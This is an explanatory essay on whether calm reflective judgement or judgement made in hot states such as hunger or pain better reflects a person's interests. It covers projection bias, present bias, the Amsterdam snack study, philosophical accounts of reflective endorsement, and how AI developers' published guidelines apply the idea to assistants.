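# Why the calm, reflective self may misjudge a person's interests

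## Calm states, hot states and projection bias

People often make plans in one bodily or emotional state and carry them out in another. For example, someone who is comfortably full after lunch resolves to eat nothing but fruit that evening. At ten o'clock, hungry and tired, the same person eats a whole bag of crisps. The person thought fruit was the better choice after lunch but preferred the crisps at ten, which raises the question of which judgement reflects their interests.

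The usual answer is to trust the judgement made after lunch, on the basis of reflective endorsement, the approval that a person gives, or would give, to a wish or an outcome after calm consideration. Some philosophers use a stricter standard, idealised reflection, which is the judgement that the person would reach if fully informed and reasoning without error. Someone who has just eaten does not meet that standard in at least one respect, because they do not know exactly what they will want and feel at ten o'clock. Psychologists and economists have found that calm people tend to get this wrong in a predictable direction.

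### Visceral factors and the two empathy gaps

In *Out of Control*, the economist Loewenstein (1996) used the term "visceral factors" for influences such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain and drug craving. Fatigue is another. By definition, a visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and, while it lasts, changes how attractive different goods and actions are relative to one another. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more desirable.

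Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors, such as hunger and fear, from tastes, which he understood as stored information about what a person likes. Tastes change slowly, through experience, while hunger and fear come and go within hours as outside circumstances change, without altering the person's lasting dispositions. He also noted that whether someone would be better off with other tastes is an abstract philosophical question, but whether they would be better off hungry or full, given the same food, has an obvious answer. A visceral factor therefore affects both what a person wants and how well off they are at that moment.

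A hot state is one in which a strong visceral factor is active. In a calm state, which much of the literature calls a "cold" state, no strong visceral factor is active. The difference is one of degree. In Loewenstein's account, people deal with visceral factors fairly sensibly at low intensity, as when a slightly sleepy person leaves work early. At moderate intensity, people act impulsively and also try to prevent themselves from doing so, for example by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. At the highest intensity, people may not make a decision at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

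People in a calm or hot state misjudge what they would want in the other. In the cold-to-hot empathy gap, a calm person underestimates how much a hot state would change their preferences and behaviour. In the hot-to-cold empathy gap, a person in a hot state underestimates how different their preferences will be once it passes, as when a very hungry diner orders more than anyone could finish. These are called empathy gaps because predicting one's own wants in another state resembles understanding another person. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, noted that researchers have demonstrated the hot-to-cold gap less often. They suspected this was because researchers had chosen to study calm people's errors, which bear on addiction, sexual risk and other practical problems.

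### Why a hot state is hard to foresee

The person at lunch knows that they will be hungry by ten but doesn't grasp how hunger will change the way they see the evening. Van Boven and colleagues traced this difficulty to four effects of emotion, which they defined broadly to include hunger, pain and craving.

Emotion draws attention. Frightening things capture and hold it, and craving focuses it on getting the drug, at the expense of every competing goal. To forecast the evening well, our planner would have to imagine being preoccupied with the crisps and barely thinking about the reasons for eating fruit. But they make the forecast after lunch, when they have all those reasons in mind.

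Emotion also shortens psychological distance, which is how far away an event or object feels. Events that arouse strong feelings seem closer, and people judge threatening or desirable objects to be physically closer than neutral ones.

Mood affects memory and also construal, the way people interpret what is in front of them. People who have listened to depressing music, for example, see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces. A hungry person and a full one may likewise look at the same cupboard on the same evening and see different options.

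Finally, emotions change what people are inclined to do. Fear prepares them to escape, sorrow makes them withdraw, and anger makes them more certain of their conclusions and quicker to act against whatever provoked them. Someone who predicts that they will be angry may not predict how ready the anger will make them to act.

Van Boven and colleagues argued that people have little or no introspective access to these processes, even while in the emotional state. This would help explain why people still make the error about hunger after long experience of it. Memory does little to correct the error either. In the experiments reported in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, people who were not tired underestimated how much visceral drives had influenced past behaviour, including their own.

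This explanation combines separate findings on attention, memory and judgement. It helps explain why the empathy gap occurs but doesn't predict how large it should be. A simpler mechanism may also explain part of the gap. In the working-paper version of the model described below, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) suggested that people anchor on their present tastes and then adjust too little for the change they expect. People would then predict the direction of the change correctly but underestimate its size, both from calm to hot and from hot to calm. The two accounts are compatible, because a person who cannot imagine the other state of mind has little to go on except the present one.

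### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this pattern into a formula. Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. In its simple form,

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person consumes, which can be any experience relevant to their well-being, such as exposure to noise or life with an illness. Their state when they consume it is s, and their state when they make the forecast is s′. The term u(c, s) is the utility c will give them in the future state, and u(c, s′) is the utility it would give them in their present state. On the left, ũ(c, s | s′) is the utility they expect, while in state s′, to get from c in state s. This forecast is a weighted average of u(c, s) and u(c, s′), where α is the weight on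 u(c, s′). The forecast is accurate when α is 0, while an α of 1 means the person expects their tastes not to change at all.

Projection bias can break a plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crisps are worth 10 to the planner when hungry and 2 when full, that an apple is worth 7 either way, and that α is 0.4. After lunch, the planner forecasts that crisps at ten o'clock will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The planner correctly expects hunger to make crisps more appealing, but underestimates how much, and so chooses the apple in advance. At ten o'clock, the hungry planner values the crisps at 10 and the apple at 7, and now prefers the crisps.

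Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people know which state is coming and misjudge only what it will do to their tastes. (They remark that it would make little difference to assume the reverse.) When a choice has consequences over many periods, a person without the bias would maximise

Uᵗ = Σ δ^τ u(c_τ, s_τ)

where the sum runs over periods τ from the present, t, to the end of the horizon, and δ, which is at most 1, discounts later periods at a constant rate. A person with projection bias maximises the same sum with each u replaced by the forecast ũ from the present state. The true preferences Uᵗ are consistent over time. The perceived ones shift whenever the person's current state shifts, and so a plan can collapse although the person has learned nothing new.

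A bad forecast doesn't always break a plan. Loewenstein and colleagues showed in the working paper that a person with simple projection bias will stick to their plans if, for any two options c and c′, the difference u(c, s) − u(c′, s) is the same in every state s. If hunger raised the value of crisps and apples by equal amounts, our planner would misjudge the value of both but still eat the apple. Plans break when people mispredict how a state will change the *relative* appeal of their options, so keeping a plan doesn't prove that the forecast was good.

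In the 2003 paper, Loewenstein and colleagues called the simple form of the formula too restrictive to serve as a general definition. Its single α implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would be equally bad at predicting their preferences under thirst and under addiction. It also doesn't allow for people who predict hunger well when full but predict fullness badly when hungry.

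Loewenstein and colleagues also assumed that the person is entirely unaware of the error. This almost has to be true of a forecast in progress, since anyone who knew that their forecast was too low would raise it. But people can know that they are prone to the error in general. They tell one another never to shop on an empty stomach, for example. Loewenstein and colleagues allowed that a model of "sophisticated" projection bias, in which people know of this tendency and still make the error case by case, might sometimes describe behaviour better.

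The quantity u is meant to represent experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while the person lives through it, as opposed to how strongly they choose it. Loewenstein and colleagues offered projection bias as one reason the two differ. But the formula takes u as given, and anyone who wants to estimate α has to find a stand-in for u.

### Estimating α from a choice of snacks

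*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes a field experiment in Amsterdam. The researchers offered free snacks to employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each employee chose a snack to receive one week later, at a stated time of day. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, borrelnoten (a Dutch nut snack), Mars bars and Snickers bars. Nobody labelled the snacks as healthy or unhealthy for the participants.

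Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day to vary hunger. They made the first visit either late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry, or straight after lunch, and promised to return at one of those two times. This gave four groups of 50. When they came back a week later, they asked each person what they would like right now and told them they could have anything, rather than simply handing over the chosen snack.

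| State at first choice → state at delivery | Unhealthy choice, one week ahead | Unhealthy choice, at the moment of eating |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry → hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated → hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry → sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated → sated | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the rates at which people in each group changed their minds.)

The choices made a week ahead give a value for α. In two of the groups, people chose in the same state in which they would eat. The unhealthy snack was chosen by 78 per cent of the hungry group and 26 per cent of the sated group. Loewenstein and colleagues, who used the study as evidence for their model, read these state-matched judgements as showing true preferences. A forecaster therefore has to foresee a change of 52 percentage points.

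Sated people who chose for a hungry moment went for the unhealthy snack 56 per cent of the time. If shares took the place of utilities in the formula, 56 would equal (1 − α) × 78 + α × 26, so

α = (78 − 56) / (78 − 26) = 22/52 ≈ 0.42

Hungry people who chose for a sated moment erred the other way, with 42 per cent where the matched group had 26:

α = (42 − 26) / (78 − 26) = 16/52 ≈ 0.31

Sated people, then, foresaw 30 of the 52 points, and hungry people foresaw 36. (Read and van Leeuwen reported 30 and 36 as the sizes of the two empathy gaps. On the definitions given above those figures measure the part of the change that people did foresee, and the gaps are the remaining 22 and 16.)

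The data do not show that calm people forecast worse than hungry ones. The two values of α differ only because 22 differs from 16, and those six points are the statistical interaction between present and future hunger, for which Read and van Leeuwen tested and found no significant effect (F < 1). With 50 people to a group, each α has a standard error of roughly 0.16. The raw counts in one of the paper's tables also differ by one person in each mismatched group from the percentages used here, and would give α values of 0.46 and 0.35. The study does establish that people allowed for their future hunger only in part, since their choices for a week ahead were influenced by both their present hunger (p < .004) and the hunger they expected (p < .001).

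A deeper reason to treat these numbers loosely is that the formula concerns utilities, while the experiment recorded choices. A small error in utility can change the choice of someone who is nearly indifferent and leave everyone else's unchanged. A share of 56 per cent would arise if every sated person had an α of about 0.4 and the group had the right spread of tastes, or if 42 per cent of them projected their present tastes completely and the rest forecast perfectly. The groups also contained different people, so the figures do not describe any individual. Finally, Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it.

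Still, inexperience is less likely to explain the errors in the Amsterdam study, because its participants had all been hungry in the late afternoon before. Researchers have reported similar errors about craving, thirst, fear and pain, but some of those states are rare, and people might misjudge them because they have little experience of them.

### Projection bias is not present bias

The last column of the table suggests that misprediction alone does not explain broken plans. People who were sated at both visits had no unfamiliar state to imagine, and could predict what they would want after lunch next week from what they wanted after lunch today. Projection bias would therefore produce no change in their choices, yet the share who took the unhealthy snack rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Among those who were hungry both times, it rose from 78 to 92 per cent.

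Read and van Leeuwen attributed this shift to present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever is immediate. They used a standard model of it:

U⁰ = u₀ + β Σ δᵗ uₜ

Here U⁰ is the value, as judged now, of a whole stream of utilities; u₀ is the utility of the present moment; uₜ is the utility t periods later, summed from t = 1 onwards; and δ is the ordinary discount rate for delay. The new term, β, is at most 1 and shrinks all later utilities by the same factor. In the worked example, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. A healthy option yields 25 at once and 200 in the following period, while an unhealthy one yields 100 in each. If eating begins now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one is worth more, at 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. If eating begins one period later, β applies to all the utilities, so the healthy option is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the unhealthy one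 0.5 × 200 = 100, which reverses the order.

Nobody in that example has mispredicted a taste. The utilities are the same on both occasions, and the person may know them exactly. Read and van Leeuwen compared their participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they want their future selves to exercise self-control that they are unwilling to exercise now.

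The pattern of switching fits this account. Between 62 and 82 per cent of those who had planned on fruit changed their minds when the snacks arrived, while at most 8 per cent in any group switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit. If the choices at the moment of eating were the true preferences, no value of α could produce the second row of the table. When it was time to eat, sated people chose the unhealthy snack 70 to 82 per cent of the time, and hungry people 88 to 92 per cent. A forecast between present and future tastes would therefore have to be at least 70 per cent, but the actual forecast was 56 per cent.

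The shift may even understate the pull of immediate rewards, since many participants felt they ought to take the snack they had originally chosen and the experimenters had to reassure them. However, participants' states may not have fully matched across the two visits. They saw the snacks both times but could eat one only at the second visit, and that prospect may have given them an appetite they did not have a week earlier. In that case, some of what looks like present bias would be an empathy gap about temptation. Read and van Leeuwen assumed that the matched groups were equally hungry on both occasions, but their design cannot test this assumption.

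The two biases have different consequences for the question of interests. If our planner's resolution failed because of projection bias, the judgement after lunch contained a factual mistake, and better information would have changed that judgement. If the resolution failed because of present bias, the planner may have known everything relevant at both times but weighed it differently. Loewenstein and colleagues made the same distinction. A person with present bias has preferences that really are inconsistent over time and can be fully aware of this, whereas in their model of projection bias the inconsistency comes only from misprediction.

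Some choices help to distinguish projection bias from present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate enjoyment. Loewenstein and colleagues considered someone who buys a durable good, such as a tent, that will last D days and cannot be used on the day of purchase. Its daily value to the buyer fluctuates around an average m̄, today's value is m₁, and the price is P. Its true expected value, net of price, is D·m̄ − P. A buyer with projection bias perceives D·m̄ + αD(m₁ − m̄) − P, where α is the strength of the bias, and so overvalues the tent on an enthusiastic day and undervalues it on a dull one. Present bias cannot explain the impulse to buy, because all the enjoyment lies in the future. People will also buy too many tents overall, because a single enthusiastic day can lead to a purchase even after many dull days without one. Saving behavior can also distinguish the two biases. By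 their analysis, people who grow used to a rising standard of living will save less than they planned under either bias, but when wealth is falling, projection bias predicts that they will save more than they planned.

Hot states can also blur the distinction because they may change how impatient people are. Loewenstein supposed in 1996 that hunger makes people short-sighted about food and would probably not affect their choices between immediate and delayed money. But *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non food rewards* (2019) found that hungry people discounted delayed rewards more steeply even when the rewards could not relieve their hunger. Our planner might therefore make two mistakes after lunch, underestimating how good the crisps will seem at ten o'clock and overestimating how much the next morning will matter then.

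## The case for letting calm reflection decide

Many philosophers and economists would side with the planner who chose fruit after lunch, even knowing that the planner misjudged the evening. They have four reasons: calm people take more into account, their judgements last longer, they give the rest of their lives due weight, and their approval makes a wish their own. Different writers supplied these reasons, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

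Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that "the calm desire for my 'good on the whole' is authoritative", and credited the thought to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop. Sidgwick meant that when another desire conflicts with the calm one, it is rational to follow the calm one, even if the other is stronger.

### Taking more into account

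After lunch, our planner can think about the taste of crisps, tomorrow's energy and a doctor's advice all at once. Sidgwick built this advantage into an account of a person's good as what they would now desire on the whole if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. This requires "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", so merely knowing that they will be hungry at ten is not enough.

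Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned this kind of definition into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at a suitable moment, and sees what happens to their desires. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it. A taste for crisps that faded once the person had pictured the next morning often enough would be irrational, while one that persisted would be rational, however unhealthy. He excluded other influences, such as rewards, another person's prestige and artificially induced feelings, including relaxation. Brandt's case for calm thought therefore rests on the facts it helps a person take in, and he gives a judgement no extra weight because the person was relaxed.

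In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person, acting as an adviser, would want them to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would unsettle his stomach further, whereas clear fluids would help. Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of his own body and circumstances and no errors of reasoning, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

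Splitting the person into an informed adviser and the self who receives the advice solves a problem that simpler accounts face. A fully informed traveller would not need a guidebook, but would still want their uninformed self to carry one. The split also separates the adviser's state from that of the person who will live with the choice. An adviser who knew exactly how good crisps taste to someone hungry and tired might recommend the crisps.

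### Judgements that last

Loewenstein distinguishes tastes, which change slowly, from visceral factors, which come and go within hours. This distinction can support the argument that calm reflection should decide because its judgments are more stable. People make promises, take jobs and raise children over years, and they couldn't plan for any of this by a standard that reversed within a day. When calm, most people give much the same answer about drink or money on one afternoon as on another.

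Reflection may also make vague preferences more stable. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, cited consumer research in which people who thought about trade-offs then stated more stable preferences. They built an AI system on that finding. A language model shows the user examples of an agent's behaviour, infers which features the user cares about and suggests others to consider. The user replies, and may change their mind while doing so. A second model then uses the whole dialogue to predict which behaviour the user would approve of.

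In two studies, with 21 and 9 participants, these predictions were 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue. This modestly supports the argument from stability. The participants labelled the test scenarios straight after the dialogue, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same labels a week later, or when tired or angry.

The argument from stability also has a weakness, because a desire caused by hunger can be stable too if it returns every evening. In a study in Amsterdam, people who were hungry when the snacks arrived chose an unhealthy one about nine times in ten, whether or not they had been hungry when they planned. Defenders of calm judgement therefore need another reason to prefer it, and the usual one concerns time.

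### Weighing the whole life

Sidgwick held that a person should care equally about every part of their life. He wrote that "Hereafter *as such* is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He allowed people to give the future less weight because it is uncertain, but not merely because it is later. This impartiality comes more easily to a calm person, who feels no urgent need for relief.

Economists reached a similar standard, even though they usually infer what benefits people from what they choose. Friedman applied that inference to himself in *Obesity, Wireheads, and the case for and Against Paternalism*. If he does not lose weight, being thinner must not be worth what he would have to give up for it. But on introspection, he seemed to be sacrificing his long-term welfare to short-term pleasure, like the characters in Larry Niven's stories who stimulate the pleasure centres of their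 brains by wire and may die of hunger because eating is too much trouble. Friedman pointed out that even someone who cared only about pleasure should take short breaks to eat, to live for more of it.

Present bias creates a difficulty for the usual practice, because the same person chooses differently at different times and an economist must decide which choice to count. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), argued for what they called the long-run perspective. They imagined the person at a moment before any of the choices arise, with nothing immediate at stake, and asked which course that person would prefer. For someone with no ordinary discounting, this means adding up the utilities of all periods with equal weight:

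U = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T

In Read and van Leeuwen's worked example, the healthy option has a long-run total of 225 and the unhealthy one has 200. The healthy option is therefore better, even though the person about to eat prefers the unhealthy one.

O'Donoghue and Rabin rejected a more cautious test, which treats the person at each moment as a separate individual and ranks one option above another only if none of these selves would object. They rejected it because a single objection can block almost any verdict. In the example, the person prefers the healthy option beforehand and again in the second period, when it yields 200 against 100. The person prefers the unhealthy option only at the moment of eating, so the long-run standard treats that preference as a failure of self-control.

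The choice of standard affects policy. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Optimal Sin Taxes* (2006) uses long-run preferences to assess taxes on unhealthy goods. If all consumers were alike and counted later health costs at only β of their value, the ideal tax per portion would be (1 − β) times the later cost of the last portion eaten. With β at 0.5, the tax equals the half of that cost the buyer ignores. The tax would have nothing to correct if the standard were instead the choice made at the moment of eating.

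Friedman objected to basing policy on the long-run standard. He accepted that he may judge his own welfare badly, even predictably, but argued that he can at least be trusted to give it a high priority, while officials who decide for him will tend to decide in their own interest. This objection concerns only who should have the power to apply the standard, not whether it correctly describes what is good for a person.

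Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to keep that power with the chooser. In *Nudge* (2008), they proposed arranging choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves", while leaving every option open. A cafeteria might put fruit at eye level and still sell crisps. But people judge differently at lunch and at ten o'clock, and the phrase doesn't specify which judgement counts. Thaler and Sunstein described bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Including self-control already favours what people plan when calm over what they want when hungry. Still, Thaler and Sunstein did not think calm choices are always better. They observed that dessert is sometimes delicious and that people may need a hot state to try something new.

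### Making a wish one's own

The other grounds concern how good a judgement is, but Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) suggests one that concerns whose judgement it is. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

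Frankfurt compared two addicts with equally powerful cravings. The unwilling addict also wants to refrain from the drug, and wants this desire to prevail over the craving. Taking sides makes the wish to refrain more truly the addict's own, and the addict can meaningfully say that the force behind the drug-taking is alien to them. If the craving wins, this addict has lost a struggle. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which prevails, and so neither wins nor loses when the craving does.

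On this account, a desire gets its authority from the person's endorsement, whether or not the person is calm. Frankfurt noted that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. Someone in a rage may fully approve of being angry. To conclude that the afternoon planner should decide, a defender must add the premise that calm people are better placed to ask which of their desires they want to act on.

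The addition is plausible when a person in a hot state cannot consider that question, and in some cases it is not needed. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein set out to explain why people often knowingly act against their own interest. Someone who reaches for a cigarette while wishing not to is disowning the act as it happens. The many people in Amsterdam who felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen may have been in a similar position, though they may also have been trying to be polite to the experimenters.

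### How hot states distort judgement

Defenders of calm judgement take most of their evidence against the alternative from Loewenstein's account of strong visceral factors, such as hunger, pain and withdrawal. As a visceral factor intensifies, people lose interest in goods that would not relieve it, until a very hungry person will trade away almost anything for food. They also focus on the present and barely consider later harms. They care less about others too, so someone in severe pain or withdrawal may betray a friend.

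Loewenstein drew on clinical reports that during a binge, cocaine users think about almost nothing except the drug. Food, sleep, money, family and even survival stop mattering to them. On Sidgwick's or Brandt's test, a choice made in this state deserves little weight, because most of the relevant facts have no influence on it, even if the person can recite them.

Defenders also point to how quickly people change their minds. An angry person sends an email at night and wishes by morning that they had not, though they have learned nothing new about the recipient. New information or a change in lasting tastes is unlikely to explain regret that comes within hours.

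However, regret is weaker evidence than it seems. The person who regrets the email is calm again, and *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* found that people who are not in a visceral state underestimate how much such states influenced past behaviour. They may remember the insult without the feeling that made answering it seem worthwhile. Some people also later regret holding back. Quick regret is the strongest evidence when the person already disapproved of the act while doing it, or when the harm is obvious to anyone, as when a sleepy driver crashes.

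### How AI developers have used the standard

Companies that build AI assistants face the same question, because an assistant that does whatever users ask at each moment may serve them badly over a year. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, says of users' dependence on the model: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A user who needs working code but has no wish to learn programming can reasonably rely on Claude. The case is different if the same person has said that they want to improve their own skills.

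Anthropic also asked Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". It contrasted this with media that people return to out of compulsion. This guidance combines the whole-life ground with the endorsement ground, but Anthropic limited both by asking Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives and not to assume too much about what they "really" want.

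OpenAI has put more emphasis on users' choices. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, the company aimed to maximise users' autonomy and avoid paternalism. The same update added a section that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), discouraged behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. Users cannot override this section, so it would protect their welfare even if they had calmly decided that they wanted an assistant that behaved this way.

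OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explained that the company distinguishes faithfulness from literal obedience. For instance, a model comparing job offers can use a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, provided that it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised a rule closer to reflective endorsement, which is that the model should check with a person when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection.

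Two examples show how much authority that rule gives to calm judgement. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user about to send an angry email they may regret. ChatGPT should help the user think, without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. In the other example, a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse later requests a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask a simple question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. The earlier, calmer instruction is a reason to check with the user, but not to refuse the order once they confirm it. If the order is for cupcakes for a child's class, ChatGPT shouldn't ask.

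These documents set out intentions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Anthropic gave a similar warning about Claude.

Fiduciary law offers an older model for serving someone's interests beyond their literal instructions. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, owes loyalty and care to the person who depends on them. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) proposed that designers of some AI systems assess users' best interests and then align the system with them. One justification they discussed is that no contract can cover every situation, so the law fills the gaps with the terms both sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated fully. Like Railton's adviser, this justification relies on a judgement that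 nobody has actually made.

### Actual calm judgement or idealised reflection

"Would endorse on reflection" can refer either to what the person will actually say when calm or to what they would say under idealised reflection. Our planner shows how much these can differ. Suppose that eating the crisps makes the planner worse off by k the next morning, which the planner foresees correctly, and that the apple has no such effect. As before, crisps are worth 10 to the planner when hungry and the apple is worth 7, but after lunch projection bias lowers the forecast for crisps to 6.8. At ten o'clock the planner knows how good the crisps are, but present bias halves the weight they give to the next morning. A fully informed judge would use the true values and weigh both times equally.

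| Cost next morning (k) | Calm planner: 6.8 − k against 7 | Hungry planner: 10 − 0.5k against 7 | Fully informed judge: 10 − k against 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Crisps | Crisps |
| 4 | Apple | Crisps | Apple |
| 8 | Apple | Apple | Apple |

The calm planner is right and the hungry one wrong when the cost is 4, but when the cost is 1, the calm planner gives up a pleasure that was worth having by the long-run criterion, the same standard that was supposed to justify trusting calm judgement. That criterion removes present bias from the calculation, but anyone who applies it while calm still has to estimate the utilities, and projection bias affects those estimates.

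The four grounds support different readings. Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton appealed to knowledge, which supports idealised reflection. Equal concern for the whole of life also supports it, if the person is to weigh each part at its true value. Stability and endorsement fit actual judgement better. Frankfurt's unwilling addict really does want to refrain, whereas the approval of a fully informed self is only hypothetical.

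Each reading also has a practical problem. An assistant can ask a user what they think when they are calm, but the answer may contain a bad forecast. It cannot ask a fully informed version of the user, an idea some philosophers doubt is even coherent, so somebody has to estimate what that version would say. This raises Friedman's worry about who does the estimating again. A defender who wants to rely on all four grounds at once therefore needs actual calm judgement to be close to the idealised kind, and that depends on how accurately calm people predict their hot states.

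## The case for trusting the person in the hot state

In the crisps example, only the hungry planner knew what the crisps were worth. After lunch the same person had put them at 6.8 instead of 10. Loewenstein, whose work on visceral factors supplied much of the case against hot states, said in an interview that "the worst mistakes we make are when we are in a cold state" (Social Science Space, *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect*, 2022).

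People who side with the hot state may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that hunger, pain or exhaustion carries information about what the body needs. A stronger claim is that someone in a hot state knows directly how an outcome feels, while someone planning in a calm state has to guess. The strongest is that the hot state's preference should win when it conflicts with the calm state's. The evidence for each claim is different, and a reader can accept the modest one without the others.

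### Hunger, pain and exhaustion as signals

Loewenstein described the uses of visceral factors as well as the damage they do. Hunger signals a need for food, pain signals possible injury, and emotions interrupt what people are doing and change their priorities. He pointed to children born unable to feel pain. Pain never clouds their judgement, but its absence puts them in more danger, so their parents have to watch them constantly in the playground.

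Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called pleasure a "go" signal and pain a "stop" signal. Pain makes people take their weight off a wounded foot, for example. Such signals work only if feelings change with the body's needs from moment to moment. Salt tastes better when the body is short of sodium, and food gives less pleasure as a meal goes on, until eating more becomes unpleasant.

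A planner may lack information about a need that has not yet arisen. Suppose a driver decides over breakfast to get home that night without stopping. By two in the morning they are drowsy, which is new evidence about their fitness to drive. If they dismiss it as weakness and keep driving, the drowsiness deepens and they may fall asleep at the wheel. Similarly, a hiker who ignores thirst goes on losing water, and one who ignores a painful ankle keeps putting weight on the injury.

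The signals are crude, however. Loewenstein noted that natural selection favours reproduction, not happiness, and that extreme fear tends to produce panic or paralysis instead of escape. People may also read a signal correctly and still choose the wrong remedy, as Railton's traveller Lonnie did when he recognised that something was wrong with him but thought milk would help.

Defenders of calm reflection can accept all of this, because the information matters whoever makes the final decision. Sidgwick's fully informed person would also want to know about the drowsiness, and a driver who pulls over because of it has revised a plan in response to new evidence.

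### Knowing how bad it is

The idea of experienced utility, or how an outcome feels at the time, strengthens the case for trusting the person in the hot state. Kahneman and colleagues took the idea from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham and contrasted it with "decision utility", the weight people give an outcome when they choose. They imagined a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and does not care which toaster he uses. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. His reaction to the shock is a more reliable sign of which toaster is worse than the choice he makes the next morning.

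To measure a longer experience, Kahneman and colleagues began with "instant utility", how good or bad each moment feels, and added up the moments:

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the integral runs over the whole episode. The function v converts reports of feeling into values that can be added. It never falls as u rises, and it is zero for a neutral moment. They derived this rule from three axioms: adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. A minute of a given pain therefore counts the same whether it comes first or last.

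Even a planner who has been through the experience before can misjudge u(t). Kahneman and colleagues described an experiment in which people misjudged pain they had felt only minutes earlier. In one trial, 32 participants held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for a further 30 seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed it to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, though less for most people. When they chose a trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end.

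Kahneman and colleagues explained this by a "peak-end" rule. People remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst moment and its last, and largely ignore its length. Those whose pain eased rated it on average at 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and at 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the peak, the short trial would leave a memory of 8.5 and the long one a memory of (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45, although the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. The same pattern appeared among patients who reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedure averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, but its length had almost no correlation (0.03) with how the patients later rated it overall.

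People can also be wrong about how they will feel. Participants in two experiments could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated exposure. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, treated such errors as a reason to consider judging policies by what people experience instead of what they prefer. Someone in pain has an advantage over both the planner and the later self because they don't have to predict the pain or remember it.

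The advantage of the person in the hot state may depend more on timing than on private access to their own feelings. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer in the room estimated the discomfort each minute. These estimates predicted the patients' later ratings (a correlation of 0.71) about as well as other patients' own reports predicted theirs (0.67). The comparison concerns remembered pain, so it does not prove that the observers knew how each moment felt. But it suggests that a planner's main handicap is having to judge the pain before it happens.

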